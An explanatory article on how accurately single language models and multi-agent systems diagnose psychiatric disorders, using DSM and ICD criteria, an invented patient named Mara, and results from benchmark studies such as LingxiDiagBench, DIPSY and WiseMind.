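# Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems for Psychiatric Diagnosis: What They Improve and What Remains Unproven

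## What do psychiatric diagnosis and a multi-agent system involve?

A psychiatric diagnosis is a clinician's judgment that a person's troubles fit the description of a named mental disorder and that nothing else explains them better. Clinicians reach it mostly by asking questions and listening. Researchers are testing large language models, the programs behind chatbots, on parts of this work. Some give the whole job to one model. Others use a multi-agent system, in which one copy of a model interviews the patient, another proposes a diagnosis and perhaps another looks for mistakes. How much dividing the work contributes is an open question, and answering it requires some knowledge of how clinicians diagnose people.

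### From symptoms to a named disorder

Mara, an invented patient, is a 34-year-old teacher. For five weeks she has felt low nearly all day, enjoyed nothing, slept badly, been exhausted and had trouble concentrating while teaching. She has started calling in sick. She does not mention ten days three years ago when she slept three hours a night, felt wonderful, talked over everyone and spent her savings on a boat. Nobody has asked about such a period, and she remembers it fondly. She was taking steroid tablets for asthma around that time.

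Clinicians compare a story like Mara's with the disorders described in one of two manuals. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, whose current edition, DSM-5-TR, dates from 2022. The World Health Organization publishes the *International Classification of Diseases*, now in its eleventh revision, ICD-11. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *About DSM-5-TR*, the DSM specifies for each disorder which symptoms must be present, how long they must last and what the clinician must first rule out.

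A diagnosis of major depressive disorder, for example, requires at least five of nine symptoms, according to *Impact of the DSM-IV to DSM-5 Changes on the National Survey* (2016), from the US mental health agency SAMHSA. One of the five must be depressed mood or loss of interest. The other seven symptoms concern appetite or weight, sleep, slowed or agitated movement, energy, guilt or worthlessness, concentration, and thoughts of death. Most of the symptoms must last most of the day, every day, for two weeks, and they must cause significant distress or impairment. The diagnosis is ruled out if the symptoms are caused by a drug or a medical condition such as an underactive thyroid, if a psychotic disorder better explains the episode, or if the person has ever had a manic episode or its milder form, a hypomanic episode.

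Mara has exactly five symptoms, has had them for more than twice the required time, and is missing work. On what she has said so far, she qualifies for a diagnosis of major depression, but the last exclusion, a past manic episode, could still rule it out. A Macmillan textbook table defines a manic episode as at least a week of abnormally elevated, expansive or irritable mood with raised energy or activity, plus three or more further symptoms such as a reduced need for sleep, unusual talkativeness or racing thoughts. (Four are needed if the mood is only irritable, and any duration is enough if the person needs hospital care.) One such episode is enough to diagnose bipolar I disorder, and SAMHSA's *DSM-5 Changes* (2016) notes that depressive episodes, though common in that disorder, are not required. A ten-day manic episode that Mara has not mentioned could therefore change her diagnosis, though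 it would not count towards bipolar I if steroids brought it on.

ICD-11 works in much the same way but leaves more to the clinician. It requires five of ten symptoms over two weeks for a depressive episode, but elsewhere it often gives no number. Reed explains in *Development and Innovation in the ICD-11 Chapter* that the revision deliberately avoids symptom counts and exact durations unless good evidence supports them, which leaves room for cultural differences and clinical judgment. Parker (2025), in *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria*, thinks the result is too vague. He notes that the symptom lists for mania and hypomania are identical and that the clinician need find only "several" of the symptoms in either case. He also criticizes the firm numbers, because under the two-week rule someone who became suicidal and incapacitated four days ago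 does not yet have a depressive episode. The vagueness matters for software because a programmer must either choose a number for "several" or leave that choice to the language model.

Counting symptoms is also the easier part of diagnosis. *About DSM-5-TR* reserves the criteria for trained professionals using clinical judgment, and *Introduction to the Diagnostic Interview* (2022), the opening chapter of a pocket guide to the manual, helps explain why. Most psychiatric symptoms are nonspecific. Tiredness can come from anemia, anxiety or sleep apnea, and most people with any given symptom have no mental illness. The clinician therefore weighs what the patient reports (symptoms) against what the clinician observes (signs), asks how the person functioned before, and ideally talks to people who know the patient. Mara's sister, for example, may remember the boat more clearly than Mara does. A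 system that works only from typed answers gets the patient's reports but few of the signs and no account from people who know the patient.

### Why a blood test seldom settles it

Mara's doctor may well order a thyroid test. An abnormal result may explain her low mood, but a normal one doesn't show whether she has depression or bipolar disorder. This is usual in psychiatry. *Validated metabolomic biomarkers in psychiatric disorders*, a review of the search for chemical markers, describes blood tests and scans as ways to exclude physical causes, with no test that can confirm a psychiatric diagnosis.

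The main exception is Alzheimer's disease, for which US regulators approved a blood test in 2025. In Nautilus' *I'm Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* (2026), a former member of the committee planning the next DSM gives several reasons why most other disorders lack a biological test. The biological changes are subtle, the disorders overlap, and a single label such as major depressive disorder probably covers several conditions with different causes, so no one marker could track them all. When researchers do find a clear biological cause, they may create a new diagnosis. *From case-control averages to validated subgroups* gives the example of anti-NMDAR encephalitis, an immune attack on the brain that can look like psychosis.

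In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association proposed a process for adding biological findings to future editions of its diagnostic manual, the DSM (*APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM*, 2026). Steve Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, told Scientific American that he doubts scientists will ever find biological markers for the disorders as the manual now defines them (*Psychiatrists plan to overhaul the mental health bible*). For now, then, researchers who test a diagnostic system have to compare its diagnoses with another judgment. This reference diagnosis, which the test counts as correct, usually comes from a clinician, an interview or the written case itself.

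### Interviews and rating scales

Clinicians who ask different questions can reach different diagnoses. Structured interviews standardize the questions to reduce this variation. *Does method matter?*, a study of diagnostic interviews in psychosis, attributes their rise partly to a project that found that British and American clinicians diagnosed patients very differently.

Two of these interviews recur throughout research on language models. The Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview, or MINI, is a quick series of yes/no questions, with one module for each disorder. The Structured Clinical Interview for DSM, or SCID, is semistructured, so the interviewer starts with set questions but also probes and judges the answers. *Psychometric properties of Structured Clinical Interview for DSM‐5 Disorders*, a study of the shorter version for clinicians, stresses that this requires clinical experience.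 The full research version covers 63 diagnoses and takes about 90 minutes on average, according to *Rapid and Accurate Behavioral Health Diagnostic Screening*. Researchers commonly treat its result as the standard for judging shorter tools. With the MINI, Mara would answer yes or no to a question about past periods of unusual energy. If she gave a hesitant "no" in a SCID interview, the interviewer could ask what she was like that summer.

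Many clinicians use neither and let the patient guide the conversation. This approach is harder to reproduce in software because the interviewer must decide at each turn what to ask next.

Depression rating scales measure only how much depression a person reports or shows. The PHQ-9 is a questionnaire on which people rate nine depressive symptoms over the past two weeks from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27. The PHQ-8 drops the item about thoughts of death or self-harm. A clinician scores symptoms on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (HAMD) after an interview. None of these three scales includes a question about mania.

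### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Psychiatric diagnosis means choosing among the disorders that could explain a person's state (the differential diagnosis), checking the exclusions, and allowing for comorbidity, the presence of two or more disorders at once. Screening, severity rating and symptom labelling are different tasks. Suppose Mara fills in a PHQ-9 and scores 16. Screening flags her for a proper assessment because her score is above 10, a common cutoff. Severity rating puts the same score in the band that clinicians call moderately severe. If a program reads her messages and tags "I was up at four again" as insomnia, it is labelling symptoms. All three results are correct, but Mara could still leave with the wrong diagnosis.

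Published studies test all four tasks, often calling them all mental health prediction. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, a review of 201 articles, found that only 64 explicitly used standard psychiatric tools or classifications to establish who had which condition. Ten referred to the DSM, eleven to the ICD, and thirty used a version of the PHQ. The other 137 used their own methods or did not specify one. In some, annotators looked for keywords or researchers applied rules of thumb to social media posts. A model that predicts which forum a post came from may be useful, but it does not diagnose anyone, and its score is weak evidence of how it would handle Mara's case.

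### What an agent is, and three ways to combine several

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a designer gives it a role, instructions and sometimes tools or a memory, and makes it part of a larger system. The underlying model is called the backbone model. Several agents may use the same backbone and differ only in their instructions, in which case they also share its errors.

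The interviewer in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) shows how many tools an agent can have. It keeps a private notepad with the evidence so far, the topics covered, unresolved points, provisional hypotheses and a plan for the next one to three questions. It can look up ICD-11 entries and 60 pieces of expert-written advice, such as how to approach a guarded patient. If the conversation turns to urgent danger, a safety tool stops the interview and flags it for a human. The model chooses when to use most of these tools. Other systems move their components through a fixed sequence of steps, and most authors call those components agents too.

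*Divided interviews.* Some systems split the interview between agents, or have one agent interview and another diagnose. In *WiseMind* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), one agent follows a map of DSM-5 decisions. After each answer, it marks a criterion as met or not met, asks for more detail, or notes a contradiction. A second agent turns the first agent's next step into a sympathetic question. With Mara, the first agent would reach the point on the map that concerns past mania, and the second might ask whether she has ever needed far less sleep than usual and still felt full of energy. In the system that Mohammadi and colleagues describe, one agent conducts the whole interview and another diagnoses from the transcript alone. If the interviewer never asks about the past, the diagnosing agent has no evidence of past mania to consider, and its best course is to report that the evidence is missing.

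The number of agents in a paper can be misleading because some may exist only for testing. *Trustworthy AI Psychotherapy* (2025) presents a workflow with three agents, but one simulates the client and would have no role in a clinic.

In some systems, several agents read the same case and each gives a diagnosis. The system then takes a majority vote, or has agents argue before a judge agent decides. *MoodAngels* (2025) uses three diagnosers and a judge. When the three disagree, two more agents debate in rounds, one arguing for a mood disorder and the other against, until the judge ends the debate.

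Suppose the record now includes the ten days. Two diagnosers settle on major depressive disorder, while a third notices those days and proposes bipolar I. In a majority vote, the first two would outvote the third. A debate would let the third point to the evidence for bipolar I, though the other two could still persuade the judge against it. But the debate has to address the right question. The *MoodAngels* agents debate whether the patient has a mood disorder. Depression and bipolar disorder are both mood disorders, so all three diagnosers would say yes and no debate would start.

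A checking agent reviews another agent's finished reasoning against the evidence or the criteria. Given a draft diagnosis of major depressive disorder for Mara, it would go through the exclusion criteria, find nothing in the transcript about past mania, and send the case back. Given a draft diagnosis of bipolar I, it should ask about the steroids. It cannot supply an answer that nobody obtained from her.

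Pure examples in psychiatry are scarce. *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar system, in which several models, each trained further on mental-health conversations, diagnose independently and a reasoning agent then reconciles their answers. That agent acts partly as a checker and partly as a judge. The diagnosing models are prompted not to express uncertainty unless no DSM-5 diagnosis applies, which makes the agent's task harder than necessary because a doubtful guess may look the same as a confident finding.

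### How researchers keep score

Most of the usual measures come from four counts. *Persian Translation and Cultural Adaptation of Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview* provides a real set, from a comparison of MINI diagnoses with reference SCID diagnoses in 170 people.

| Disorder | Both positive | Only MINI positive | Only SCID positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder | 68 | 7 | 5 | 90 |
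| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 165 |

For bipolar disorder, sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder whom the test identifies, 68 of 73 (93%). Specificity is the share of people without the disorder whom the test correctly identifies as not having it, 90 of 97 (93%). Precision is the share of positive results that are correct, 68 of 75 (91%). F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number, twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.92. Accuracy is the share of all 170 people on whom the two interviews agree, 93%.

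For PTSD, the MINI's accuracy is even higher, at 97.6%, but only because almost nobody in the group had the disorder. The MINI detected one of the two people who did, and three of its four positive results were wrong, so its sensitivity is 50%, its precision 25% and its F1 0.33. Classifying all 170 people as not having PTSD would give an accuracy of 98.8% but miss both cases.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures how far two sets of diagnoses agree beyond what chance would produce:

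kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two interviews' rates of positive results plus the product of their rates of negative results. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For PTSD, chance agreement is 96.5%, so the observed 97.6% is only slightly higher and kappa is just 0.32. That estimate is very imprecise because it rests on only two PTSD cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.92. For bipolar disorder, the study reports a kappa of 0.85.

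These numbers depend partly on what a test is compared against and who is tested. *Performance evaluation of a novel screening tool for depressive episodes in COMISA*, a study in people with both insomnia and sleep apnea, collects earlier results for the MINI. Its specificity for major depressive disorder was 0.88 against the SCID and, in another comparison, 0.63 against unstructured interviews by mood disorder specialists. Precision also falls as a disorder gets rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so a tool that does well in a psychiatric clinic can produce mostly false positives in the general public.

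When a system chooses among many disorders, researchers often report top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which its first-ranked diagnosis matches the reference. A system that handles common disorders well can score highly on this measure even if it misses every rare one. Averaging F1 across the disorders, with equal weight for each, makes such failures visible.

Severity ratings need a different measure, because a prediction can be slightly or badly wrong. Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors. If three people score 16, 11 and 4 on the PHQ-8 and a model predicts 13, 9 and 5, the errors are 3, 2 and 1 points and the mean absolute error is 2. Even a 2-point error can matter on a scale that runs to 24. It puts the second person's predicted score below the usual cutoff of 10, so a clinic that relied on the prediction would not call them back.

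## How accurate is a single language model at psychiatric diagnosis?

A multi-agent system has to beat one model working alone, but a single model's accuracy varies widely between tasks. *LingxiDiagBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 92.3% on one task and 28.5% on another. Scores depend a lot on how many disorders a test allows as answers, and on whether the model reads evidence already gathered or has to ask for it.

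### Reading a psychiatrist's notes

*Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.0 and GPT-3.5 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Plus on the admission notes of 9,923 inpatients from six psychiatric centers in China. Each model received the patient's age, sex, main complaint, history and psychiatric examination, but not the admission diagnosis. A one-sentence prompt asked for the most likely diagnosis. The reference was the discharge diagnosis, which a senior physician had confirmed. Pairs of psychiatrists scored each answer as exactly right, partly right (for example, "mood disorder" for a manic episode) or wrong, without knowing which model had produced it.

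GPT-4.0 was exactly right for 71.7% of patients, partly right for 16.3% and wrong for 12.0%. GLM-4-Plus was exactly right for 69.3% and GPT-3.5 for 68.8%. GPT-4.0 was only about three points ahead of GPT-3.5, an earlier generation of OpenAI model, which suggests that good notes make the task fairly easy. Accuracy varied widely between disorders, as GPT-4.0's results for seven of the ten ICD-10 groups show.

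| Disorder group | Patients | Exactly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance use | 243 | 85.6% | 5.3% |
| Schizophrenia and related | 2,470 | 77.2% | 4.2% |
| Mood | 3,646 | 75.1% | 9.5% |
| Personality | 86 | 68.6% | 27.9% |
| Anxiety and stress-related | 1,991 | 67.6% | 16.8% |
| Organic, such as dementia | 597 | 66.0% | 8.5% |
| Childhood-onset behavioral and emotional | 635 | 44.9% | 41.7% |

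GPT-3.5 did far worse on personality disorders, at 23.3%, and tended to misclassify them as mood disorders. GPT-4.0 recognized all eight patients with autism or a related developmental disorder, but its precision for that group was only 0.308, so it must have given the diagnosis to about 18 other people, most of whom had childhood behavioral disorders. GPT-4.0 was exactly right for 78.9% of patients aged 60 or over and 61.0% of those under 18. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because older patients have steadier symptoms, longer histories and fuller records.

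The 71.7% figure may overstate the model's accuracy. The researchers excluded 2,896 of the 12,819 records screened because the record was incomplete or the diagnosis unclear, and those are the patients with whom a clinician might most want help. They also left drug names in the notes. A patient on lithium probably has bipolar disorder, and a model can infer that without considering the symptoms. On the other hand, the prompt was minimal, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by two or three percentage points in a pilot on 200 cases.

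The study counts one diagnosis per patient, so it doesn't test comorbidity. More importantly for a patient like Mara, a psychiatrist had already asked the questions, so the results can't show whether a model would have asked about past mania.

### How clinicians do on similar material

Sun and colleagues did not ask any clinicians to diagnose from the same notes, so it is hard to know whether 71.7% is good. Other researchers have compared models with clinicians, mostly on a much smaller scale.

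Raballo, Ravenda and Mira (2025), in *Diagnosing schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, tested language models on two written cases, one obvious and one subtle, that earlier researchers had given to leading international psychiatrists. Only 33% of the psychiatrists had diagnosed both correctly. Six larger or commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude-3.5-Haiku, Gemini Flash 1.5, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and Mixtral-8×22B) diagnosed both correctly, while three small ones (Phi-3.5-mini, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.2-3B) mistook the subtle case for depression. Two cases are far too few to estimate accuracy. Both patients also had a schizophrenia spectrum disorder, so a model that gave every patient that diagnosis would have been right both times.

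*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models and clinicians identify symptoms, a step that comes before diagnosis. A trained actor played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia in three interviews. A group of 108 clinicians, most early in their careers, rated each of 100 symptoms from the standard AMDP system as present, absent or impossible to assess. Ten models did the same from transcripts, and three experts set the reference ratings.

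GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview agreed with the experts on 72% of ratings, compared with 68% for the average clinician. The clinicians had video and the models did not, which makes the result more impressive. But the lead is uncertain, because GPT-5.1's advantage was not statistically significant in any of the three interviews after correction for multiple comparisons, and the researchers had picked GPT-5.1 as the best of ten models on those same interviews. The 72% figure also comes from majority votes over three runs.

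The clinicians were more accurate as a group than individually. Their most common rating was wrong on 69 of the 300 items, while GPT-5.1 was wrong on 84. GPT-5.1 was still more accurate than the average clinician.

The clinicians and GPT-5.1 also made different mistakes. Of the clinicians' 69 combined errors, 44 were rating a symptom "present" or "absent" when the experts thought the interview did not give enough information to tell. GPT-5.1 was more cautious. Its most common error (28 of 84) was rating a symptom impossible to assess when it was absent. Nine AMDP items, such as restlessness and blunted affect (a reduced range of emotional expression), depend on watching the patient. GPT-5.1 declined to give 17 of the 27 ratings for these items, which is reasonable because it had only a transcript.

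A model can be useful when its mistakes differ from those of clinicians. Lenz and colleagues simulated using GPT-5.1 as a tiebreaker when two clinicians disagreed. Compared with choosing between the clinicians at random, this raised accuracy on the disputed items by 27 percentage points for depression, 25 for mania and 11 for schizophrenia. Using a board-certified clinician as the tiebreaker raised it by 21, 22 and 18 points, respectively.

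Adding the official AMDP definitions to the prompt did not reliably help the models. It raised GPT-5.1 from 70% to 72% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 67% to 62%, and the average of all ten models fell slightly. Adding retrieval to a system therefore may not improve its answers.

Language models aren't consistently cautious either. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (2026) found that models tended to rate ordinary experiences as clinically relevant in some of the interviews they handled worst. For instance, they could give a person who worried about being bullied a high score for suspiciousness. Larger models generally did better, although gemma-3n-E4B-it performed strongly with modest computing power. In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* (2026), ChatGPT's total scores on the Hamilton depression scale agreed closely with the reference, but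 human experts did better on individual items. ChatGPT repeatedly overrated insomnia and physical symptoms and sometimes added up the total wrongly, so a good total can hide errors that matter for diagnosis.

Researchers at UTHealth Houston and Yale built a system that uses Qwen3-Omni to analyze video of actors playing patients with schizophrenia, obsessive-compulsive disorder or bipolar disorder. According to Geekweek's *Psychiatra czy sztuczna inteligencja?*, the system rates ten features of a mental status examination, including mood, speech, delusions and suicidal thoughts, and its overall assessment came close to that of teams of psychiatrists. It made mistakes on appearance and subtle movements, the kind of information that video is supposed to add to a transcript.

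### Why more possible answers lower the score

In all of these comparisons, someone else had gathered the evidence. *LingxiDiagBench* tests models both with and without that help, on three tasks of increasing difficulty. Xu and colleagues built its 16,000 artificial consultations in Chinese, modeled on outpatient records from the Shanghai Mental Health Center. In one version of the test, a model diagnoses from a finished dialogue. In the live version, it first interviews a simulated patient. The interviewer and the diagnoser are separate agents, but they share a backbone model and never compare conclusions, so the result is close to a single-model baseline.

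The easiest task is telling depression from anxiety, which DeepSeek-V3.2 did correctly for 92.3% of live patients. But the model only had to choose between those two diagnoses, because the test excluded anyone with both disorders or with a different one, such as bipolar disorder.

In the next task, the model chooses among four answers: depression, anxiety, both, or something else. Grok-4.1-Fast had the best live score, 43.0%, compared with 25% for guessing evenly. Worry and poor sleep are often present in both disorders, so the model must now decide whether a symptom belongs to the disorder it has already found or points to another one.

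With twelve categories, the best live score was 28.5%, again from Grok-4.1-Fast. Some of the categories are closely related, such as a depressive episode and an unspecified mood disorder. The scoring is also strict. On finished dialogues, Qwen3-8B ranked a correct diagnosis first in 45.9% of cases, but its accuracy was 1.2%, probably because accuracy counts a case only when the model lists exactly the right set of diagnoses. Grok-4.1-Fast ranked a correct diagnosis first for 37.5% of live patients, which is a fairer figure to compare with other studies.

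Xu and colleagues trained a standard text classifier, a much simpler program that looks only at how often words occur, on their artificial dialogues. It slightly outperformed the best language model, with a combined score of 0.533 across the three tasks, compared with 0.521 for Grok-4.1-Fast. The classifier had the advantage of learning from labeled examples, and artificial dialogues may contain telltale wording. On 1,709 real cases, Qwen3-32B scored 0.548 and the best classifier scored 0.494. The classifier had far fewer examples to learn from there, so it isn't clear whether its earlier lead came from the labeled examples or the telltale wording.

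### Why asking is harder than reading

Grok-4.1-Fast's results show what changes when a model has to conduct the interview itself.

| What the model did | Depression or anxiety | Four answers | Twelve categories | Correct diagnosis ranked first, of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a finished dialogue | 84.1% | 47.0% | 35.1% | 46.5% |
| Interviewed freely | 88.6% | 34.0% | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| Interviewed with a five-phase guide | 81.8% | 30.0% | 24.0% | 29.0% |
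| Interviewed with the guide and retrieval | 88.5% | 43.0% | 28.5% | 37.5% |

Xu and colleagues blame poor questioning. A model reading a finished dialogue has the answers to an interviewer's questions, while a model conducting a live interview has only the answers to the questions it asks. If it settles on depression early and asks six more questions about sleep and appetite, the answers are unlikely to reveal a different disorder. Retrieving guidelines for the three most likely disorders probably helps by suggesting what else to ask. Polished conversation is not enough for an accurate diagnosis, since a language model's ratings of interview quality correlated only moderately with diagnostic accuracy (r = 0.43).

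Poor questioning can't fully explain Qwen3-32B's lower accuracy in live interviews. It ranked a correct diagnosis first in 47.0% of cases when it read finished dialogues, but in 34.0% when it interviewed live with the five-phase guide. Qwen3-32B had also conducted the interviews in the finished dialogues with the same guide, and the researchers had then cleaned up inconsistencies. That cleaning, or a different selection of patients, probably explains part of the gap. The gap was much smaller with patients based on real records, where Qwen3-32B scored 47.2% on finished dialogues and between 42.5% and 47.0% live, depending on the interviewing method.

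The live test also appears to be small, whereas the finished-dialogue test used 1,000 cases. The live scores on the two harder tasks are all multiples of 0.5%, as they would be with 200 patients, and the depression-or-anxiety scores fit a group of about 50. If 92.3% means 48 people out of 52, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 97%, which is too wide a range to conclude that interviewing improves accuracy on the depression-or-anxiety task.

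### Following the questions one by one

*DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that shows where an interview goes wrong. Many simulated patients volunteer too much, so a poor question can get a useful answer. To prevent this, DIPSY's simulator first identifies which item in the patient's hidden profile the question is about, then passes only that item to the part that writes the reply. If the question matches nothing in the profile, the patient denies the symptom or expresses uncertainty. A DIPSY version of Mara would not mention the boat when asked about sleep.

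After every answer, the tested model lists the disorders it considers possible. DIPSY compares this list with a reference list of all disorders that fit the evidence so far, derived from a database of DSM criteria. Suppose Mara's first answers leave four possibilities: major depression, bipolar I, bipolar II and adjustment disorder. A model that lists major depression and generalized anxiety has one of its two disorders right, a precision of 0.50, and has found one of the four on the reference list, a recall of 0.25. DIPSY's main measure, the Jaccard score, is the number of disorders on both lists divided by the number on at least one, here one out of five, or 0.20.

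A separate score gives credit for questions that could distinguish between the remaining candidates or establish a required criterion, and no credit for questions about what is already settled. Another measures how much of the evidence required for the final diagnosis the model has collected, whether or not that diagnosis is correct. Two psychiatrists' ratings of the lists correlated moderately with the Jaccard score (r = 0.43), as did their ratings of the questions with the question score (r = 0.46), so these two scores partly reflect what clinicians value.

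Five models each interviewed 345 simulated patients, covering 23 disorders, for up to 20 turns per patient. These are the results when GPT 5.6 Terra played the patients and extracted the evidence for scoring.

| Interviewing model | Accuracy | List precision | List recall | Question score | Average turns | Evidence collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.9% | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 8.4 | 0.69 |
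| GPT 5.4 | 73.9% | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 15.1 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.1% | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 7.3 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 235B | 46.1% | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 11.5 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.4% | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 19.4 | 0.63 |

With Gemini 3.1 Pro as patient and judge, the three leading models had similar accuracy, between 69.6% and 77.4%, but conducted their interviews differently. GPT 5.4 keeps more diagnoses under consideration and takes about twice as many turns as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which asks better-targeted questions. Claude Sonnet 5 keeps a short list that is usually right, but it risks dropping the true diagnosis early. Most of the models shared this risk, since they had higher precision than recall, which means they tended to rule out disorders before they had the evidence to do so.

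The weaker models fail in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B considers a reasonable list of diagnoses but asks questions that do little to narrow it, and it uses nearly all its turns. Qwen3 235B settles on a diagnosis with less evidence. In 30% of Llama's interviews and 19% of Qwen's, the model collected enough evidence to support its diagnosis, but the diagnosis was still wrong. Mara could receive a well-documented but incorrect diagnosis of major depression in this way.

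DIPSY's scores of 70% to 77% are not comparable to the 28.5%, because DIPSY tests newer models and each of its patients fully meets the criteria for one target disorder, with no borderline cases or second diagnoses. Shin and colleagues also leave out rapport, which affects how much a real patient will disclose.

### Training one model to keep asking

A single model can learn to interview better. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite practice on simulated patients. An automatic grader scored each interview, and training reinforced the behavior that earned higher scores. They then compared the trained and untrained versions, giving both the same instructions and tools. Psychiatrists played the patients in 60 scenarios, once for each version, and other psychiatrists graded the transcripts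 without knowing which version had produced them.

The graders judged the trained model's differential diagnosis appropriate in 68.3% of interviews, compared with 33.3% for the untrained model. A typical interview lasted 60 turns with the trained model and eight with the untrained one. Both models had the same instructions, so better prompting cannot explain the difference. A multi-agent interviewer that outperforms an untrained model might therefore still do worse than that model after training.

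Even the trained model often ended interviews too soon. In a larger set of 127 scenarios with simulated patients, it failed to ask about at least one critical topic in 60.6% of interviews, down from 96.9% before training. This measure is strict because a single missed topic counts against the model, but missing one is also enough to get Mara's diagnosis wrong.

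## Does dividing the diagnostic interview among agents help?

An interviewer has to respond to what the patient just said while keeping track of the topics that remain. Single models often skip some of those topics, and even the model that Schmidgall and colleagues trained to interview missed a critical topic more often than not. Dividing the work might help, because one agent can track the remaining topics while another talks to the patient.

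Four systems divide the interview in different ways. Only Wu and colleagues, who built WiseMind, compared a divided system's diagnoses with those of a single agent using the same model and diagnostic rules. Adding a second agent raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, though this estimate has wide uncertainty. Giving a single agent the rules as a decision graph instead of as retrieved text raised accuracy by 33 points.

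### How the four systems work

*MAGI* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the MINI, the quick yes/no interview, among four agents. A navigation agent follows the MINI's branching tree and picks the next item, so a patient can't make the system skip an item by changing the subject. A question agent puts the item into conversational words, explains unfamiliar terms and responds to distress. A judgment agent decides whether the answer settles the item. If Mara answers a question about loss of interest with "I'm just tired of everything", the judgment agent can send the item back for a clearer question. After five turns without a usable answer, the system offers her a choice between two fixed answers. A diagnosis agent checks which symptoms are present, how long they have lasted and whether anything rules the disorder out, and it links each conclusion to something the patient said.

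DSM5AgentFlow, the system in *Trustworthy AI Psychotherapy*, works through a 23-item screening questionnaire from the American Psychiatric Association that covers 13 areas, including depression, mania, sleep and substance use. Its therapist agent mostly rewords the existing items as friendly questions, although the paper describes the system as generating questionnaires. The agent also keeps a list of unanswered items. A simulated client replies from a written profile. A diagnostician agent then retrieves the five most relevant passages of the DSM-5, names a disorder, cites the client's words as evidence and recommends treatment.

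WiseMind follows a graph of DSM-5 decisions instead of a list. The first agent chooses one of four actions (met, not met, more detail or contradiction), and that choice determines what the second agent asks about next. For a patient with depressed mood, the path covers substances and medication first, then medical conditions, and later past manic or hypomanic episodes. Even though medication comes early, Mara might not mention the steroids, because she took the tablets three years ago and the question would be about what is causing her low mood now.

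Mohammadi and colleagues built PsyCIDRA, whose interviewer agent chooses every question itself, without a list or graph to follow, using its notepad, expert-written advice and ICD-11 entries. The diagnoser agent marks each piece of evidence in the transcript as present, denied, unclear or never assessed, ranks the disorders that could explain it, and gives up to three diagnoses or none.

### What WiseMind's second agent adds

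Wu and colleagues wrote 192 patient profiles, three for each of 64 depressive, bipolar and anxiety diagnoses, and ran 1,206 simulated dialogues. Their best version of WiseMind ranked the correct diagnosis first in 85.6% of cases. The table compares it with simpler versions. Every agent ran on GPT-4o except in the last row. The empathy ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, come from separate sessions with human testers.

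| Version | Accuracy | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no added knowledge | 31.6% | 0.42 |
| One agent, example cases | 35.6% | 0.28 |
| One agent, retrieved text | 37.7% | 0.42 |
| One agent, decision graph | 70.7% | 0.51 |
| Two agents, text but no graph | 38.6% | 0.68 |
| Two agents, decision graph | 80.2% | 0.69 |
| Two agents on different models, decision graph | 85.6% | 0.82 |

Adding a second agent hardly changed accuracy without the graph (37.7% to 38.6%) but raised it by 9.5 points with the graph. The second agent had a clearer effect on empathy, which rose by 0.25 without the graph and 0.18 with it. This is expected, since the second agent mainly phrases the questions.

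Even the 9.5-point gain may not come entirely from dividing the work. The single agent with the graph is listed without the four explicit actions, so adding the second agent may have added those as well. Removing the option to ask for more detail lowered the two-agent system's accuracy to 55.5%, and removing the option to flag a contradiction lowered it to 49.8%. Both figures are well below the single agent's 70.7%, which would be surprising if the division itself were responsible for most of the gain.

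The benefit also varied by disorder. With GPT-4o in both roles, adding the second agent raised accuracy from 55.5% to 83.3% for depression and from 80.0% to 84.0% for anxiety, but lowered it from 76.7% to 73.3% for bipolar disorder. Using different models for the two roles raised accuracy for bipolar disorder to 93.3% and lowered it for anxiety to 76.0%. The overall figure of 85.6% is the unweighted average across the three disorders.

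These swings probably reflect small numbers. The 95% confidence interval around 85.6% is about 9 points either way, as expected with 64 cases, whereas 1,206 independent cases would give about 2 points. The scores for the two-agent versions are also consistent with 64 results, one for each of 24 depressive, 15 bipolar and 25 anxiety diagnoses. If so, the version with different models was right in 54 cases and the version with one model in 52. A difference of two cases is weak support for the researchers' advice to give each agent a different model. The version with different models may also have benefited from using a better model for diagnosis. The paper's example pairs Mistral for reasoning with Claude for conversation, and Mistral was one of the stronger models at diagnosis in its tests.

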